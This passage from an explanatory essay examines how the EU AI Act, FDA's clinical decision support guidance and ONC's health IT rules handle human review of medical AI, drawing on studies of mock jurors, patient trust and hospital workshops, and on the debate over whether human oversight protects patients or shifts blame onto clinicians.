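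None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### The US test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and these can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, it has to meet four conditions:

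1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

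The fourth condition replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. The rash system fails the first condition because it analyzes a photograph, so it remains a device however good its explanations are. A system that suggested diagnoses from the doctor's typed description of the patches could qualify.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. It isn't binding, but developers who want the exemption have good reason to follow it. For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her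 patients.

All of that is the same for every patient, but FDA also wants the output to point out what is missing or unexpected in the particular case. For the man with the rash, the display might show "tick bites: not recorded". FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user.

In FDA's view, software for critical, urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

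Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA still hasn't settled which decisions count as time-critical. Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. Experiments since then give the concern better support, because they found that clinicians do follow wrong advice. But they do not show that urgency is the right criterion. A doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time to review the advice than one in an emergency, even if her patient could safely wait a week.

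FDA has also relaxed its 2022 guidance, which required software to offer more than one option. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The old requirement was not obviously safer, since the radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did little better than those without AI.

But the new policy also has a weakness. One of the FDA's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If our doctor entered the oval patches but not the tick bite, the software would put pityriasis rosea at 95 percent and might leave out Lyme disease.

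The exemption depends on whether the software enables the doctor to review its advice, but she may never review it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not ask them to measure how many errors users catch. Developers could measure this by deliberately including errors in the advice during a test.

### Disclosure rules for predictive tools

A second set of US rules covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software hospitals use for these records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about it available to users since January 2025, including who developed and paid for the tool and its intended use. HIMSS's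 *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to describe these facts in plain language and could put them on the screen or behind a link.

ONC has now dropped this requirement. Its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on October 28 and takes effect on December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification.

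ONC's main reason was that most clinicians didn't use the information. That is believable, but the reports of low use came from developers, who bore the cost of providing the information. Clinicians' lack of interest could also be a reason to show them the few facts that bear on each answer instead of a link to 31 items.

Nonalgorithmic reports that some people who commented on the proposal thought the information mattered most to the hospital staff who buy tools and monitor their safety, so the doctor at the bedside may not have been its main reader. Hospitals and clinicians also complained that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

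They can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small clinic has less power to insist on them than a large hospital group. The clinic may not save money either. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC expects developers to invest their savings rather than lower their prices. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

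Developers who want the exemption from device regulation still have to let doctors review the basis for a recommendation, so some disclosure will continue. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software before hospitals start using it, so a hospital may have to find out for itself whether the information is adequate.

### How mock jurors judged a radiologist

A doctor who disagrees with a system may also have to defend her decision in court. In an experiment published in 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a malpractice claim against a radiologist who had missed a problem that an AI had flagged on a scan. Nearly 75 percent found against the radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. If about half the participants judged each version, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage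 points.

This gives radiologists a legal reason to decide before seeing the AI's output. The first reading is evidence of independent judgment, and the second shows that the radiologist considered the AI's flag before rejecting it. A hospital could have its software log both readings.

However, the log would not show how carefully the radiologist looked at the scan. Someone who glances at the scan, clicks "normal" and then opens the AI's result would produce the same record as someone who studied the scan for five minutes first. Deciding before seeing the AI's result also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, judging by Everett and colleagues' trial.

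More than half the jurors still found against the radiologist who read the scan twice, so the experiment also gives doctors a reason not to disagree with the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks 100 flags are false alarms and is right about 98 of them. If she orders further tests for all 100 patients, 98 get a test they did not need, but nobody can accuse her of ignoring a warning. If she dismisses all 100 flags, she misses disease in two patients, and their records show that the AI flagged it. She might order the tests to protect herself, even if they do the patients as a group more harm than good. The same pressure could help where doctors too often reject good advice from the AI.

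The result is about a radiologist who rejected a correct flag, so it does not show how jurors would treat our doctor if she accepted "pityriasis rosea" and the patient had Lyme disease. If they were lenient because she had followed the software, accepting its advice would usually be legally safer for her. If they blamed her for not asking about tick bites, she would face legal risk whether or not she followed the software. Mock jurors' opinions are also only a rough guide to real cases, in which lawyers call expert witnesses and many claims settle before a verdict.

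### What patients and hospital staff want from a reviewer

Patients also seem to prefer that the doctor decide first. For *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. The AI highlighted features in images of the retina and, in some versions, also suggested a diagnosis to the doctor.

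In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the physician's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Highlighting therefore made no clear difference, while a suggested diagnosis lowered trust. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the physician made an assessment before looking at the AI's output. Its statistical estimates imply these averages for trust:

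| | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Physician sees the AI's output from the start | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| Physician makes an assessment first | 5.54 | 5.36 |

When the physician decided first, the loss of trust from a suggested diagnosis shrank from 0.64 points to 0.18, which could be due to chance. In their written answers, many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician, and some wanted the physician to state or record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

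The participants were about 25 on average, and none was really ill. They also read exactly when the physician looked at the AI's output, which a real patient would know only if the doctor said so. A hospital that wanted this benefit would have to tell patients how its doctors use the system. The experiments measured whether people trusted the decision, not whether the decision was more likely to be right.

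In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked people at Geneva University Hospitals what information and safeguards they wanted. They held six workshops, each with 20 to 29 participants, including clinicians, administrators, patients, caregivers and medical students. In one workshop, participants sorted possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory. The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked first; 84 percent called it essential and nobody called it accessory. Explaining the main factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence tied for second, each rated essential by 68 percent.

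The participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much transparency they would need before accepting each of five uses of AI. The average was about 6.5 for a public chatbot that answers health questions and more than 7.7 for software that recommends treatment. Participants thought the risk was greatest when AI decided which patients to see first, but they demanded more transparency for diagnosis and treatment. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that people's demands depend on the consequences for the patient as well as the immediate risk.

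A briefing of up to 20 minutes on how explanation methods work and where they fail hardly changed the ratings. People who understood the methods better did not become more willing to do without other safeguards.

These figures come from a small group of volunteers at one hospital and describe what people said they wanted. When the researchers proposed concrete ways to guarantee contact with a person, support weakened for the highest-stakes uses, where participants needed human review most, because they doubted that the hospital could provide it.

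### Whether human review protects patients or shifts blame

Defenders of human review can cite cases in which reviewers changed the outcome. The hotline workers in Allegheny County still investigated many of the families whose software scores were wrongly low. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot program in Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65. In Texas, AI approved 62 percent of requests for treatment, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. If the AI's answer had been final, many patients would have gone without treatment or waited longer for it.

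This doesn't prove that the AI was wrong about all 22. The program may have used AI to approve the easy requests and pass the rest to people, in which case the reviewers were doing their share of the work rather than correcting the AI's mistakes. The clinicians were also explicitly asked to judge a specific request, unlike a doctor who sees a suggestion in the middle of a consultation.

Critics reply that a nominal reviewer can take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". She argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often cannot provide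 the oversight that policies require of them, and that these policies make it easier for governments to justify using flawed software.

This could happen in medicine under the US exemption. A developer avoids device regulation partly because a doctor can review the software's advice. If she then misses an error, the developer can argue that the decision was hers, even though she may have had two minutes to review advice from software that took years to build.

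Human review can protect some patients and still shift blame to the reviewer. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the doctor catches 20 of them. Those 20 patients are better off, and her review helps patients overall if she doesn't reject too many right answers in other cases. In the other 30 cases, she has approved a wrong answer and may be the first person the patient sues. Removing her would spare her that risk but leave all 50 errors uncorrected.

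There is also a good argument for keeping a person responsible. Kempt and Nagel point out that a physician can answer for a diagnosis in a way that software cannot. A patient can ask the physician why she chose it, and a medical board can take away her license. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by making developers and hospitals responsible for the conditions in which people oversee a system, but a malpractice suit may still focus on what the physician did.

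Green proposes requiring an agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it. For a hospital, that would mean planting errors in the system's output and testing whether its doctors catch them at their normal pace of work. If they caught only a few, the hospital could not honestly count their review as a safeguard. It would have to give them more time or better information, or stop using the system for those decisions. Neither Article 14 nor FDA's guidance explicitly requires such a test.
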